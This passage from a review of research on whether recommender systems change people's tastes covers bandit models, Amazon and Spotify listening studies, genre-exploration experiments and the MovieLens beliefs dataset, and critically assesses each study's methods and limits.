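With both weights at 0.3, a person who starts firmly against a proposal at −1 and sees only articles in favour at +1 finishes at about +0.14. If they gradually stop clicking, they return to −1. If they cut back only when they notice themselves drifting too far, they can keep the drift within a limit they choose. The return to −1 depends on Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's assumption that influences outside the platform pull people back, which they test only by simulation. But if Maya has learned to follow a jazz solo, skipping jazz for a month may not undo that.

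### An algorithm that doesn't know it is changing people

A system can change people without anyone having designed it to. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a contextual bandit that fits one constant taste vector, $\theta$, to all the user's past reactions and recommends item $k$ with probability

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{\,a\,w_k\cdot\theta}}{\sum_j e^{\,a\,w_j\cdot\theta}}$$

where $w_k$ is the item's vector. The constant $a$ sets the balance between exploration and playing safe. At zero the system recommends everything equally often, and at very high values it almost always recommends the item with the highest predicted score.

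Meanwhile, the user's true taste moves part of the way towards each recommendation, as in the exposure equation, but by a smaller fraction each time. Lankireddy and colleagues justify this slowing by citing research suggesting that early experiences shape preferences most. The assumption is important because the algorithm's estimate also moves in smaller steps as its records accumulate. The estimate can catch up with a user whose taste changes more and more slowly, but might never reach one whose taste keeps changing at a steady rate.

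Where the two come to rest, the estimate equals the true taste, even though the algorithm's central assumption was false throughout. The true taste also equals the average of the items on show, weighted by how often the system recommends each. A catalogue of two opposite items, +1 and −1, makes this easy to work out. The average recommendation is then $\tanh(a\theta)$, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so a resting taste $y$ has to satisfy

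$$y = \tanh(a\,y)$$

If $a$ is 1 or less, the only solution is zero. The user ends up indifferent between the two items and sees both equally often, wherever they started. If $a$ is 2, there are solutions at about +0.96 and −0.96 as well, and at +0.96 the system shows the positive item 98% of the time. Two people who began on either side of neutral can finish near opposite ends. Zero is still a solution, but the slightest lean to one side now grows. (One of Lankireddy and colleagues' theorems states that tastes near any resting point return to it, which isn't true of this one.)

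For catalogues in general, there is provably a single resting point when $a$ is small enough. When $a$ is very large, the resting points lie at individual items or at averages of items that tie for the top score. Engineers usually think of $a$ as a setting for how fast the system learns, but if tastes follow recommendations, it also determines whether people's starting tastes persist. In this model, even heavy exploration changes tastes, drawing everybody to the middle of the catalogue, while heavy exploitation draws each person to some corner of it.

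In this analysis, a single taste vector's predictions become accurate even though the customer's taste has moved a long way. This weakens the argument that tastes must be stable because a company's fixed profiles predict each customer better every year. But the result depends on the user rule, which Lankireddy and colleagues borrow from earlier work and test only in simulation, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

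### Tastes that stay fixed but stay hidden

A person can also end up with narrow habits without any change in taste. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, assume that a person's true tastes never change, but that the person doesn't know them and works them out from experience. What the person learns depends on which things they have tried together, and the provider, such as a streaming service, chooses those combinations.

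An experience is a bundle $x$ of goods or attributes, such as a film with a certain director and a certain actor. It gives the person enjoyment of

$$u = \alpha + x \cdot \beta + \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is a known baseline, $\beta$ holds the true values of the attributes and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as a headache. The person estimates $\beta$ by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. If $X$ is the table of all past bundles, the uncertainty in the estimates is $\sigma^2 (X'X)^{-1}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. When the entries of $X$ just record whether an attribute was present, the matrix $X'X$ counts how often each attribute has appeared and how often each pair has appeared together.

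Say Ann has seen nine films with both the actor and the director, one with only the actor and one with only the director. She knows very well how much she enjoys the pair and poorly which of them she has to thank. The variance of her two estimates, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$, depends on what she sees next:

| Next film | Actor | Director |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Another with both | 0.52 | 0.52 |
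| One with the actor only | 0.34 | 0.38 |

If a person has seen nine films that combine the same two features, she learns almost nothing about her tastes from a tenth, while a film with only one of the features improves her estimates of both. Della Lena and colleagues prove a general version of this for a provider that knows nothing of the person's tastes. The provider slows her discovery of those tastes most by offering bundles that follow the dominant pattern in her past consumption, made of things that are already common and often appear with other common things. Discovery is fastest when the provider offers whatever breaks the strongest correlation in that consumption. Surveys of recommenders have found that they over-recommend popular items, and if the theory is right, this keeps people ignorant of their own tastes even when they enjoy every recommendation.

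A provider that does know the person's mistakes can do worse. If Ann overrates the director by 1 point and underrates the actor by 1 point, a film with both is on average as good as she expects, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. If she underrates the actor by 2 points and overrates the director by 0.5, the film is 1.5 points better than she expected. Because her record is evenly balanced, she raises both estimates equally and overrates the director even more.

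For Joe, this reverses some of the advice from Dean and Morgenstern's rule. Under that rule, films that mixed romance with spectacle gently drew him towards romance. But if he has always liked romance without knowing it, he can't tell from mixed films which part he enjoys, and he would learn more from a single romance without spectacle.

The fruit-buying experiment by Delaney and colleagues supports the premise that people can settle into a routine while still misjudging things they would value. But its participants never had to work out how much each part of a bundle contributed. Della Lena and colleagues assume that people divide credit for a good evening as a least-squares program would, but real viewers may give the credit to the star. The paper applies the theory to the film industry as an illustration rather than a test.

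### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) uses Amazon's own records to examine whether the company made it harder for readers to change their preferences between 1998, when it introduced a form of collaborative filtering, and 2018. The question draws on sociologist Shoshana Zuboff's argument that companies that profit from predicting their customers have a reason to make them more predictable.

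Rystrøm uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury devised in 2019 and first tested on MovieLens. For each reader and each category, such as thrillers, it computes a score for every period by multiplying each book's rating by how well the book fits the category and adding the results. The reader's recent scores define a normal band, which covers everything within two standard deviations of their average. A score that rises above the band and later drops below it counts as a change of preference. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between.

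Suppose a reader's thriller scores run 5, 3, 4, 3, 1, and the band stays at 2 to 4.5. The 5 is above the band and the 1 is below it, so the barrier is the sum of the scores in between, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A reader who went from 5 to 3 to 1 would have a barrier of only 3. A long run of middling scores is taken to mean that the reader had to give the system a lot of evidence before it registered the change.

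The raw data contain about 51 million ratings from about 15 million people. Amazon's book data had no scores for how well a book fits a category, so Rystrøm estimated them from how often category labels occur together. Among people with more than 20 ratings, 50,626 had changed preference by this definition, or roughly one in 300 of the original 15 million. He then modeled how the logarithm of the barrier varied with the date, controlling for the number of ratings each reader made during the change and for stable differences between readers and between more than 300 categories. The barrier rose over time, and the trend was highly significant.

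With so many records, though, even a tiny trend would be statistically significant, as Rystrøm notes. He also had no data on what Amazon recommended or on books that people bought but didn't rate. The study has no comparison group of similar readers who saw no recommendations, so it can't separate the recommender's effect from other changes over the twenty years, including changes in Amazon's customers, its catalogue and how people used the star scale. Since the barrier is a sum of ratings, it would rise if readers simply started giving higher ratings.

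The measure also leaves out the easiest exits, because someone who goes straight from above the band to below it has no middling scores to add up. It also omits anyone whom the system kept from changing at all. Rystrøm himself questions whether the measure captures difficulty, since a reader may tire of thrillers slowly for reasons unrelated to Amazon.

He contrasts his work with a 2014 study by Nguyen and co-workers, who could compare MovieLens users who followed recommendations with users who didn't. The films people encountered became slightly less varied over time, but the narrowing was smaller among those who followed the recommendations. The study doesn't settle what happened at Amazon, because users chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations and MovieLens is a non-commercial university project.

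Barrier-to-Exit also covers change in only one direction, from high interest in a category to low. It leaves out readers who used to find gardening books tedious and have grown to love them, and a fixed profile might prevent that sort of change.

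## Spotify listening records and experiments with unfamiliar music

If a person comes to enjoy a new kind of music, it should appear in their streaming records alongside the music they already played. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) examines how varied people's listening was and how that changed over a year. The main data cover about 70 billion song plays by more than 100 million users over four weeks in July 2019. Most of the analysis uses only data from paying subscribers, because the free service limits what people can choose.

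Spotify's software gives each song a vector of 40 numbers. It learns them from more than 850 million playlists, so songs that people often put in the same playlist end up with similar vectors. The researchers average the vectors of all the songs a user played, weighted by the number of plays, and call the result the user's taste profile. They then measure how close the songs lie to that average:

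$$GS = \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the vector of song $j$, $w_j$ is the number of times the user played it, $\mu$ is the average vector, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A score near 1 means the user plays very similar songs.

Suppose all the vectors have the same length. Someone who divides their plays equally between two Beatles songs 20 degrees apart scores 0.98, while an equal split between a funk song and a Gregorian chant at right angles to each other scores 0.71. Heavy users' scores centre on about 0.5, the score of someone who divides their plays equally among four songs all at right angles to each other.

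A single taste vector can also lead to poor recommendations for the fan of funk and chant. This listener's average lies halfway between the two genres, so a system that looks for songs close to it will pick music slightly like both, which the listener may not want at all.

### Self-directed and recommended listening

Anderson and colleagues counted a play as self-directed if the user searched for the song or played it from their own collection or another user's playlist. They counted personalised playlists, automatic radio stations and playlists by Spotify's editors as programmed, so this category includes some human choices. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was less varied than self-directed listening.

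That doesn't prove that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. Maya, the folk listener who might come to like jazz, could put on a folk station while she works and search for jazz when she wants a change. Her programmed listening would be narrower even if the station had no influence on her. Anderson and colleagues mention this explanation and the possibility that recommendations do push people towards narrower listening, and their data fit both.

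How varied a person's listening is changes slowly. The researchers ranked subscribers by how varied their listening was, compared with others who played about as many songs. The correlation between people's ranks in July 2018 and a month later was 0.72, and after a year it was 0.56. One month is a noisy sample of anyone's listening. If noise explains the whole shortfall in the first month, the true correlation over the year is about 0.56 / 0.72, or 0.78. A person's taste can still change without changing their score. Someone who gives up folk for metal keeps the same score if they listen to metal as narrowly as they once listened to folk.

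Some subscribers' listening did broaden. By July 2019 they were playing relatively more from their own playlists and collections, and relatively less from every kind of programmed source, than subscribers whose listening had narrowed. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people broaden their listening by moving away from recommendations. But part of this is arithmetic, because self-directed listening is more varied to begin with. Anyone who does more of it will usually have a more varied total, even if their tastes haven't changed over the year.

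Spotify has a commercial reason to care about variety. Among the most active users of the free service, those with the most varied listening became subscribers at a rate 38 percentage points above the average for all free users, compared with 3 points above it for those with the narrowest listening. Varied listeners were also less likely to leave. But keen music lovers probably both listen widely and pay for the service, so recommending more varied music to everyone else might not turn them into subscribers.

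Anderson and colleagues also cite a study by Datta and co-workers, who found that people listened to more music, and more varied music, after they started streaming. Access to a huge catalogue may therefore broaden listening even if recommendations do not.

### When people explore

Mok, Way and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, followed 100,000 American subscribers from 2016 to 2019. They counted a track as a discovery the first time a person played it in the record. After 10,000 plays, the average listener had played 2,668 different tracks, so about 73% of plays were repeats. People kept adding new tracks throughout the four years while they went on playing a growing stock of old ones.

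Discoveries came in bursts. Among listeners aged 25 to 34, the share of plays that were discoveries typically varied by 17 percentage points across the middle half of a person's weeks. When the researchers shuffled each person's plays at random, the variation fell to 12 points. Weeks with many discoveries also tended to follow one another. A recommender might do well to offer unfamiliar songs during a burst and hold them back at other times, but the records can't show whether people would like the songs more during a burst.

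Older listeners seemed to explore more. Tracks that listeners were playing on Spotify for the first time made up 16% of plays among 18- to 24-year-olds, compared with 22% to 26% in the older groups. The difference came from music released before 2014, since all ages discovered recent music at similar rates. However, some of this exploration may have been people returning to music they already knew. If a 55-year-old woman looks up an album she owned as a teenager, every track counts as a discovery.

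The number of new tracks people discovered was only weakly correlated with the breadth of their taste (0.15 from week to week and 0.19 over the four years). Someone can play a hundred unfamiliar folk songs without playing any other genre. The youngest listeners explored least, yet their listening grew more varied, while listeners over 45 explored more and ended up with the least varied listening. A service that advertises how many new songs it introduces to its users may only be giving them more of the same genre.

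### Routes from one genre to another

In *Where To Next?*, Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues (2021) try to forecast a listener's future tastes by pooling data on how all listeners' tastes change. Koren had thought such forecasting too difficult. They used the listening records of 10,000 British Spotify users over 18 quarters, from the start of 2016 to the middle of 2020, and assigned each track to one of 4,430 genres. On average, users moved further over time from the genres they had played in the first quarter.

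The model works with the share of a person's plays that go to each genre. If $\pi_t$ is the list of shares in quarter $t$, then

$$\tilde{\pi}_t = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\pi}_{t-1} + \gamma\,\pi_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{\pi}_{t+1} = \tilde{\pi}_t A$$

The first equation averages the person's history, with more weight on recent quarters. The fitted $\gamma$ was 0.36, so the latest quarter counts for 36%, the one before for 23%, and so on. The table $A$, which is the same for everyone, gives the rate at which listening moves from each genre to every other genre in the next quarter.

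Suppose Maya's weighted history is 80% folk and 20% jazz. If 10% of folk listening moves to jazz each quarter and 5% of jazz listening moves to folk, her forecast jazz share for the next quarter is (0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.95), or 27%.

Sanna Passino and colleagues tested the forecasts on the final quarter by measuring the share of each person's listening that the model assigned to the wrong genres, which averaged 37.8%. Predicting that people would repeat the previous quarter gave 38.9%, so knowing how other people's listening had changed helped only a little. A standard matrix factorisation of each person's average listening over the whole period did much worse, at 50.9%. Some of that error comes from compressing 4,430 genres into 50 numbers, but the result still suggests an average over several years poorly predicts what someone will play next.

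A difference of nearly 40% from one quarter to the next may overstate how much people's tastes change, because the genres are extremely narrow and new releases, moods and seasons also affect what people play. Someone who moves from one branch of indie rock to another has changed genre by this measure, even though what they enjoy has changed little.

The model was better at predicting which genres a listener would try for the first time. It scored a genre the listener went on to try above one they didn't 89% of the time. These scores would still be hard to turn into recommendations, because each listener tries only a few of the 4,430 genres. A list long enough to include most of those few would consist mainly of genres the listener never plays.

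The table can also be used to find routes between genres. The best intermediate step between garage rock and Madchester (the paper's examples are Oasis and Joy Division) is Sheffield indie, the genre of the Arctic Monkeys. For longer routes, the software looks for the chain of genres whose weakest link is as strong as possible. Some links run mostly one way. The estimated rate of movement from jamgrass to jam band music is 0.87, but the reverse rate is 0.0014.

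Sanna Passino and colleagues propose using such chains to lead a listener to a distant genre in manageable steps. It is unclear whether this would work. The people who went from garage rock to Madchester chose to do so, and may have been the ones most likely to enjoy it. Spotify's playlists could also have created some of the links by putting the two genres together.

### What the match to a profile is worth

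A service has to assign recommendations at random to find out whether they cause a change. Anderson and colleagues ran one such test for a week with 540,000 users of the free service. It measured users' immediate response to recommendations rather than any change in taste. The test used seven playlists, each of music from one decade. From a pool of more than 400 songs, the software chose 70 to 100 for each user in one of three ways: the most popular songs, those closest to the user's average vector, or those that a neural network predicted the user would play to the end.

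| Change in method | Listeners | Plays | Skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest songs instead of popular songs | Varied | +10.0% | +4.7% |
| | Narrow | +25.7% | +2.9% |
| Neural network instead of closest songs | Varied | +1.8% | +0.9% |
| | Narrow | +1.3% | −9.8% |

The profile was clearly useful. Replacing the songs closest to it with popular ones would reduce plays by about 20% among narrow listeners and 9% among varied ones. The drop may be smaller for varied listeners because their average often falls between the kinds of music they like.

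Popular songs are not the same as unfamiliar ones, so the test doesn't directly measure how much exploration reduces listening. Songs from well outside a person's taste might reduce plays more than familiar hits do. A week is also too short to show whether listeners would have come to like them. Mok and colleagues cite a podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues that found a similar tension between varied listening and engagement.

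### Six weeks with a genre of one's own choosing

In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) asked regular Spotify users to choose one of 13 genres that they were curious about and explore it for six weeks. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each person a list of genres that started with those furthest from their current taste. Classical was the most common choice. Excluding people who failed an attention check, 338 completed the first two of the four sessions and 251 completed all four. The drop was partly because the researchers didn't invite back a few people who had barely used the tool.

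The tool scored each song in the chosen genre as

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{match to the listener} + (1-w) \times \text{match to the genre}$$

With $w$ at 0.8, a classical playlist for a fan of fast, cheerful pop would lean towards fast, cheerful classical pieces, while at 0.2 it would lean towards typical classical music. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of these settings for the first playlist. From the second session on, people could adjust $w$ with a slider.

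The starting playlist influenced where people set the slider a week later, but the effect faded by the later sessions, when most people set it near the middle. Enthusiasm also declined. About 86% said they had listened to the first playlist more than once, compared with 55% for the third. The share who deleted at least one song rose from about 1% to nearly 10%.

To look for a change in taste, Liang and Willemsen compared each person's most-played Spotify tracks at the beginning and end of the study. They measured how far these tracks were from the chosen genre in energy, cheerfulness, danceability and use of acoustic instruments. The average distance fell by 0.034, which is unlikely to be due to chance (test statistic 5.4). If the comparison included all 251 people, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If those changes also followed a bell curve, roughly 63% of people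 moved towards the genre and 37% moved away.

The tool saved the playlists to people's Spotify accounts and the researchers asked them to listen, so simply following that request could move their most-played tracks towards the genre. Consistent with this, the most-played tracks of people who used Spotify every day moved less than those of people who used it a few times a week, presumably because the playlists made up a smaller part of their listening. Liang and Willemsen also point out that they can't tell whether the tool caused the change, since everyone in the study used it.

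The starting playlists were assigned at random, which gives a better test. People who began with typical music from the genre moved further towards it than people who began with songs matched to their own taste, and the playlist probably caused some of that difference. But the study still measured what people played, and they could play more classical music during a study of it without growing to love it.

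Liang and Willemsen also found that when the chosen genre was close to a person's taste, the two starting playlists pleased them about equally. When the genre was distant, people found the typical music more satisfying and more helpful, which casts some doubt on the idea of easing people in. Perhaps someone who has decided to find out about classical music wants to hear what it is like.

### An hour of electronic music

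In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) recruited 110 young adults from Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to electronic music. For the first four weeks of the 12-week study, participants listened to their usual music. Then, every weekday for four weeks, they heard a three-minute mix of excerpts from four little-known electronic tracks. The mixes added up to one hour. Participants received no mixes during the last four weeks.

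The researchers divided participants into two groups with similar attitudes at the start. One group heard a different genre of electronic music each day, out of 20, and the other heard only trance. The researchers left out people who had missed too much of the study and analyzed the remaining 94 (45 in the varied group and 49 in the trance group).

Participants reported whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day, which gave a score from 0 to 5. Openness rose slightly by the end of the four weeks of listening ($p$ = .05). Four weeks later, the difference from the start was no longer significant ($p$ = .16). Porcaro and colleagues infer that openness fades quickly once the music stops. But both differences were tiny, and the fact that only the first was significant is weak evidence of fading. The typical participant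 also started at 4 out of 5, which left little room to rise.

Variety had no clear effect on openness. At the end, the estimated difference between the groups was 0.09 points in favour of trance, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the study could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point. It also lacked a comparison group that heard no electronic music, so some of the small rise in both groups could have come from answering the same questions every week.

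Variety did make people more curious. After each mix, participants could open a YouTube playlist of the full tracks, but they received no extra pay for doing so. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with nine in the trance group. Yet the varied group seemed to like the mixes slightly less, though the evidence for this is weak ($p$ = .10), and some of its members opened the playlists even on days when the group disliked the music.

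The varied group learned some things about the genre rather than about themselves. At the start, 79% disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, and after four weeks only about half did. Someone who dismisses electronic music as party music has an opinion about the label, and hearing 20 kinds of it may reveal that they already had a taste for one of them. That would be preference discovery rather than preference change.

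At the end of the study, people rated how open they had been to the music beforehand at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and how open they were afterwards at 3.5. That is a larger change than the questionnaires had recorded during the study. The questionnaires used a different scale, so the changes aren't strictly comparable, but people may have remembered themselves as less open than they had been.

Openness was also a poor guide to behaviour. The 66 participants with Spotify records played about 56 electronic tracks each over the 12 weeks, out of almost 1,500. At three minutes a track, that is about 14 minutes a week, whereas the typical participant had said at the outset that they would be open to two hours.

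### Gradual steps towards a genre

*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of stepwise route that Sanna Passino and colleagues had proposed. The team, from Delft University of Technology and the music video service XITE, asked each participant to pick 20 songs they enjoyed and an unfamiliar genre they wanted to get to know. Participants then rated 120 songs in six steps of 20 over up to 14 days.

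One group got songs from the target genre from the start. The other two started with songs close to their own taste and moved gradually towards the genre. The software links every song to its 10 nearest neighbours and traces many paths from a person's favourites to different parts of the target genre. One of the gradual groups followed these paths at random. For the other, the software chose among the paths based on the person's reactions.

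The software keeps an estimate of how likely the listener is to like the songs on each path. Every path starts with one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike, so its estimate is 50%. If the listener likes a song on one path, that path has two likes and one dislike, and its estimate rises to about 67%. If another path's song at that step is fairly similar to the liked one, with a similarity of 0.5, that path gets half a like, and its estimate rises to 60% (1.5/2.5). To choose the next songs, the software draws a random value for each path from the range of estimates that fit its feedback so far, then uses the 20 paths with the highest values. A path with little feedback has a wide range, so it can still draw a high value and be chosen.

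| | Target genre at once | Gradual steps | Gradual steps with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14.3 | 42.3 | 47.7 |
| Share of target-genre songs liked | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Final liking for the genre, out of 7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The gradual groups heard more songs close to their existing favourites, so comparing total likes is biased in their favour. The share of target-genre songs that people liked is a fairer measure. People in the first group liked about one in eight of these songs, and people in the gradual groups liked about one in three. Even so, the gradual paths may have led people to songs at the edge of the genre that resembled what they already enjoyed. The advantage of using feedback was too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

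People who went straight to the target genre at first reported liking it more than the gradual groups did, but their liking soon fell, while the gradual groups' liking rose steadily. The people with the most exposure to the genre ended up liking it least, which counts against the exposure rule some modellers use, in which a taste moves towards whatever the system shows. The result fits better with Dean and Morgenstern's rule, under which Joe could come to like romance through spectacular films with some romance in them.

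The groups were very small. Of the 49 people who signed up, 30 began the study and 21 finished it, and some participants worked for the music service. People who hated the songs may have been more likely to leave, or people who enjoyed them may have lost patience with the surveys. Even if two more people in the first group had finished and both had rated the genre 6, the group's average would have risen only to about 3.0, so dropouts alone probably don't explain the gap. But participants knew which genre they were supposed to be getting to know, and those who could see steady progress towards it may have given the answers they thought were expected.

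Nonnemaker and colleagues found that gradual steps worked much better, while Liang and Willemsen found that people exploring a distant genre preferred typical examples. These results may not conflict, because the studies differed. Even Liang and Willemsen's most personalised playlist contained only songs from the target genre, whereas the paths in the Delft study by Nonnemaker and colleagues began outside it. The Delft participants also had to listen to 120 songs in two weeks, which could make a genre tiring. Typical songs might suit someone who is curious about a genre for an evening, while a gradual route might suit someone who intends to keep listening to it.

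### How far tastes moved, and who decided

The changes in the two larger experiments were small compared with the ordinary variation in people's listening. In the six-week study, the average shift was about a third of the typical variation in shifts between people. The Delft study reports a much larger difference, nearly three points on a seven-point scale, but it had only six participants, too few for a firm estimate. All three studies also relied on people who had agreed to take part, and two selected people interested in exploring a genre. Listeners who never ask for anything new may respond less, and they are the ones a fixed profile is most likely to keep away from unfamiliar music.

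There is even less evidence that the changes last. Only the electronic music study surveyed people about their tastes again after the recommendations had stopped, and the initial change was too small to tell whether it lasted. Liang and Willemsen took their final measurement while people still had the playlists in their accounts.

The changes were most clearly voluntary in the two exploration studies, where people chose the genre themselves. Participants in the electronic music study did not choose the genre, and their attitudes changed least. But they also heard only an hour of music and were already fairly open to the genre, so this doesn't show that people resist a taste someone else picks for them.

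Nonnemaker and colleagues warn that a company could use their method to lead listeners towards sponsored songs or whatever earns it the most money. The software would work in the same way, since it takes the target genre as given. Listeners might enjoy each step and never learn that someone else had chosen the target.

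## Asking MovieLens members what they expect to enjoy

The listeners in the exploration studies told the researchers which genre they wanted to get to know. A service can also ask about a single item, such as how much someone expects to like a particular film. If these predictions are accurate, the service can learn how much people would like films they haven't seen, and so fill some of the gaps that selective feedback leaves in their profiles.

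From March 2023 to May 2024, the non-commercial film site MovieLens asked its members how much they expected to enjoy films they hadn't seen. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes the prompt, which took up the second row of the homepage, just below the site's recommendations. It showed eight films under a note that asked for "what you think about movies you haven't seen before". Members could mark each film as seen or not seen. Those who clicked "not seen" predicted their rating on the site's usual scale from half a star to five stars, and rated their certainty from 1 to 5.

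Three of the eight films were random picks from a monthly pool of mostly popular, highly rated or recent titles. Four came from the recommender's top hundred films in that pool for that member, and one was a recent release.

### Matching guesses to later ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used the answers to compare members' guesses with recommenders' predictions. Of 26,020 guesses, they found 551, from 277 members, where the member had no record of seeing the film before and rated it at least a day after guessing. The typical gap was 58 days. They required at least a day because 202 ratings had arrived within half an hour of the guess, which is too soon for anyone to have watched the film, so these members were probably correcting a wrong answer.

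Chen and colleagues compared each guess with MovieLens's prediction and with predictions from three models they trained. Two were matrix factorisation and a neighbourhood model, the types Koren had used on the Netflix ratings. The third, a stacked model, combined all the machine predictions with facts such as the film's age and genre, and learned to weigh them from other members' later ratings.

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average miss, in stars | One member's films in the right order |
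|---|---|---|---|
| Member's guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stacked model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

The members' guesses were the most accurate, but they beat the best model by only about a tenth of a star per film. The guesses were also right on average, whereas MovieLens predicted half a star too high. When Chen and colleagues added the guess to the stacked model, its mean squared error fell 26%, from 0.92 to 0.69. The improvement held when they fitted the models to early guesses and tested them on later ones.

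To explain why a member might know something that the models don't, Chen and colleagues divide a rating into four parts:

$$y_{im} = q_m + \mu_i + \tau_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $q_m$ and $\mu_i$ correspond to the film's and the member's offsets in matrix factorisation, $\tau_{im}$ is the match between member $i$ and film $m$, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is chance variation on the evening of viewing. With millions of ratings, a recommender can estimate the first two well, but it can estimate the match only from what the member has already rated. The member may also know that she disliked the trailer, or that she loves the director but never rated the earlier films. After Chen and colleagues subtracted estimates of $q_m$ and $\mu_i$, the members' guesses had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained of the ratings, compared with 0.47 for the best model.

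The comparison puts MovieLens at a disadvantage because 445 of the 551 films came from the 100 it ranked highest for each member. Its predicted ratings for those films were all high and varied little, so a strong correlation was unlikely. Among the 60 films from the broader pool, its correlation was 0.54, still below the members' 0.84. The result for the top-hundred films still matters, because choosing among films that all look promising is a large part of what a recommender does.

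The trained models used everything a member had rated up to the moment of the guess, and their scores depended heavily on how recent those data were. When Chen and colleagues instead stopped the data at the start of the month, the correlation for matrix factorisation dropped from 0.54 to 0.42. They didn't test sequence models or other newer recommenders, which might narrow the gap further.

### Where the machines draw level

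A recommender mostly has to rank films for one person. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of films that the same member later rated differently, checking whether each forecast had put the better-liked film first. Members' own forecasts did so 72% of the time, and the trained models' did so 64% to 67% of the time. Adding members' guesses to the stacked model raised its score from 66% to 71%. Only 77 members had rated at least two films differently, so both differences could be due to chance. The 26% fall in error therefore doesn't guarantee that asking members would produce better lists.

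The models also did as well as the members, or slightly better, on a set of old and heavily rated films. In 238 cases, a member had clicked "not seen" for a film they had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for MovieLens, matrix factorisation and the neighbourhood model. Half of these films had more than 18,000 ratings, and the members had typically rated almost 2,000 films each, so the models had a lot of data.

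In the main sample, the members' lead over matrix factorisation was larger for films with few ratings. It also seemed larger in genres that a member seldom rated, though that pattern is less certain. For films in the least familiar genres, the members' correlation was 0.74 and matrix factorisation's was 0.57. This is some evidence that people have some idea of what they would enjoy outside their usual genres, at least among films they are willing to watch.

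### Unanswered prompts and unwatched films

Members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered, and about 86% of the people who saw them never gave a guess. The first figure overstates their reluctance, because each visit to the homepage could add eight unanswered prompts even if the member never looked at the row. Aridor and colleagues found that a film's popularity had almost no effect on whether people answered. But those who answered were volunteers on a site for film enthusiasts, and casual viewers may know less about what they will like.

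A bigger problem is that members were more likely to watch films they expected to enjoy. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of guesses that seldom led to a rating. If only one in fifty similar guesses led to a rating, for example, that guess would count fifty times. With these weights, the members' correlation was 0.75, and no recommender in that comparison exceeded 0.54.

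The correction covers only films with at least 195 earlier ratings, and it assumes that people who watched a film were like people who made a similar guess but didn't watch it. If two women each expect to give a western two stars, and one watches it because a friend says it is her sort of film, her rating is a poor guide to how the other would have rated it. So these data can't show how often people would enjoy the films they avoid, which is what matters most for a fixed profile.

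Making a guess might also influence the later rating, much as seeing a displayed prediction does. If members were repeating a number they remembered, the guesses should lose their advantage over time. The guesses correlated better with later ratings than matrix factorisation did, by 0.15 in the main sample, 0.09 among ratings made at least 90 days after the guess and 0.22 among those made at least 180 days after it, so this lead didn't steadily shrink. But the guesses lost their lead in ranking, putting 56% of pairs in the right order among ratings made at least 90 days later, compared with 66% for matrix factorisation. We would expect this loss if members were forgetting their guesses, though only 27 members had enough ratings for this test.

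The 238 films that members had forgotten rating are a better check, because a guess can't influence a rating that already exists. The 0.67 correlation suggests that the guesses contain information about taste, but it may partly reflect dim memories that members wouldn't have of films they had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether members were copying MovieLens's predictions, which appear elsewhere on the site. Members' guesses matched the site's predictions, to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time. Pairing each member's guesses at random with the predictions for other films gave a match rate of 13.1%, so there was little copying.

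### What a recommendation does to expectations

Members' guesses could still depend on what the site had recommended to them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment with 1,006 MovieLens members over about six months in 2021 (*The Economics of Recommender Systems*, 2022). For each member, they took the 750 unrated films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. Within each group, they randomly chose one film for the site to leave alone, one it could ask about in a survey, and one it could both recommend and ask about.

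Leaving out groups in which no film ever came up, members watched 1.2% of the films in the first set, 1.4% of those in the second and 3.2% of those in the third. Drawing attention to a film therefore had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. With a looser measure that counted any new rating as a viewing, asking about a film added 1.1 percentage points and recommending it added another 1.3. The survey may have inflated the 1.1-point figure by prompting members to rate films they had seen long ago.

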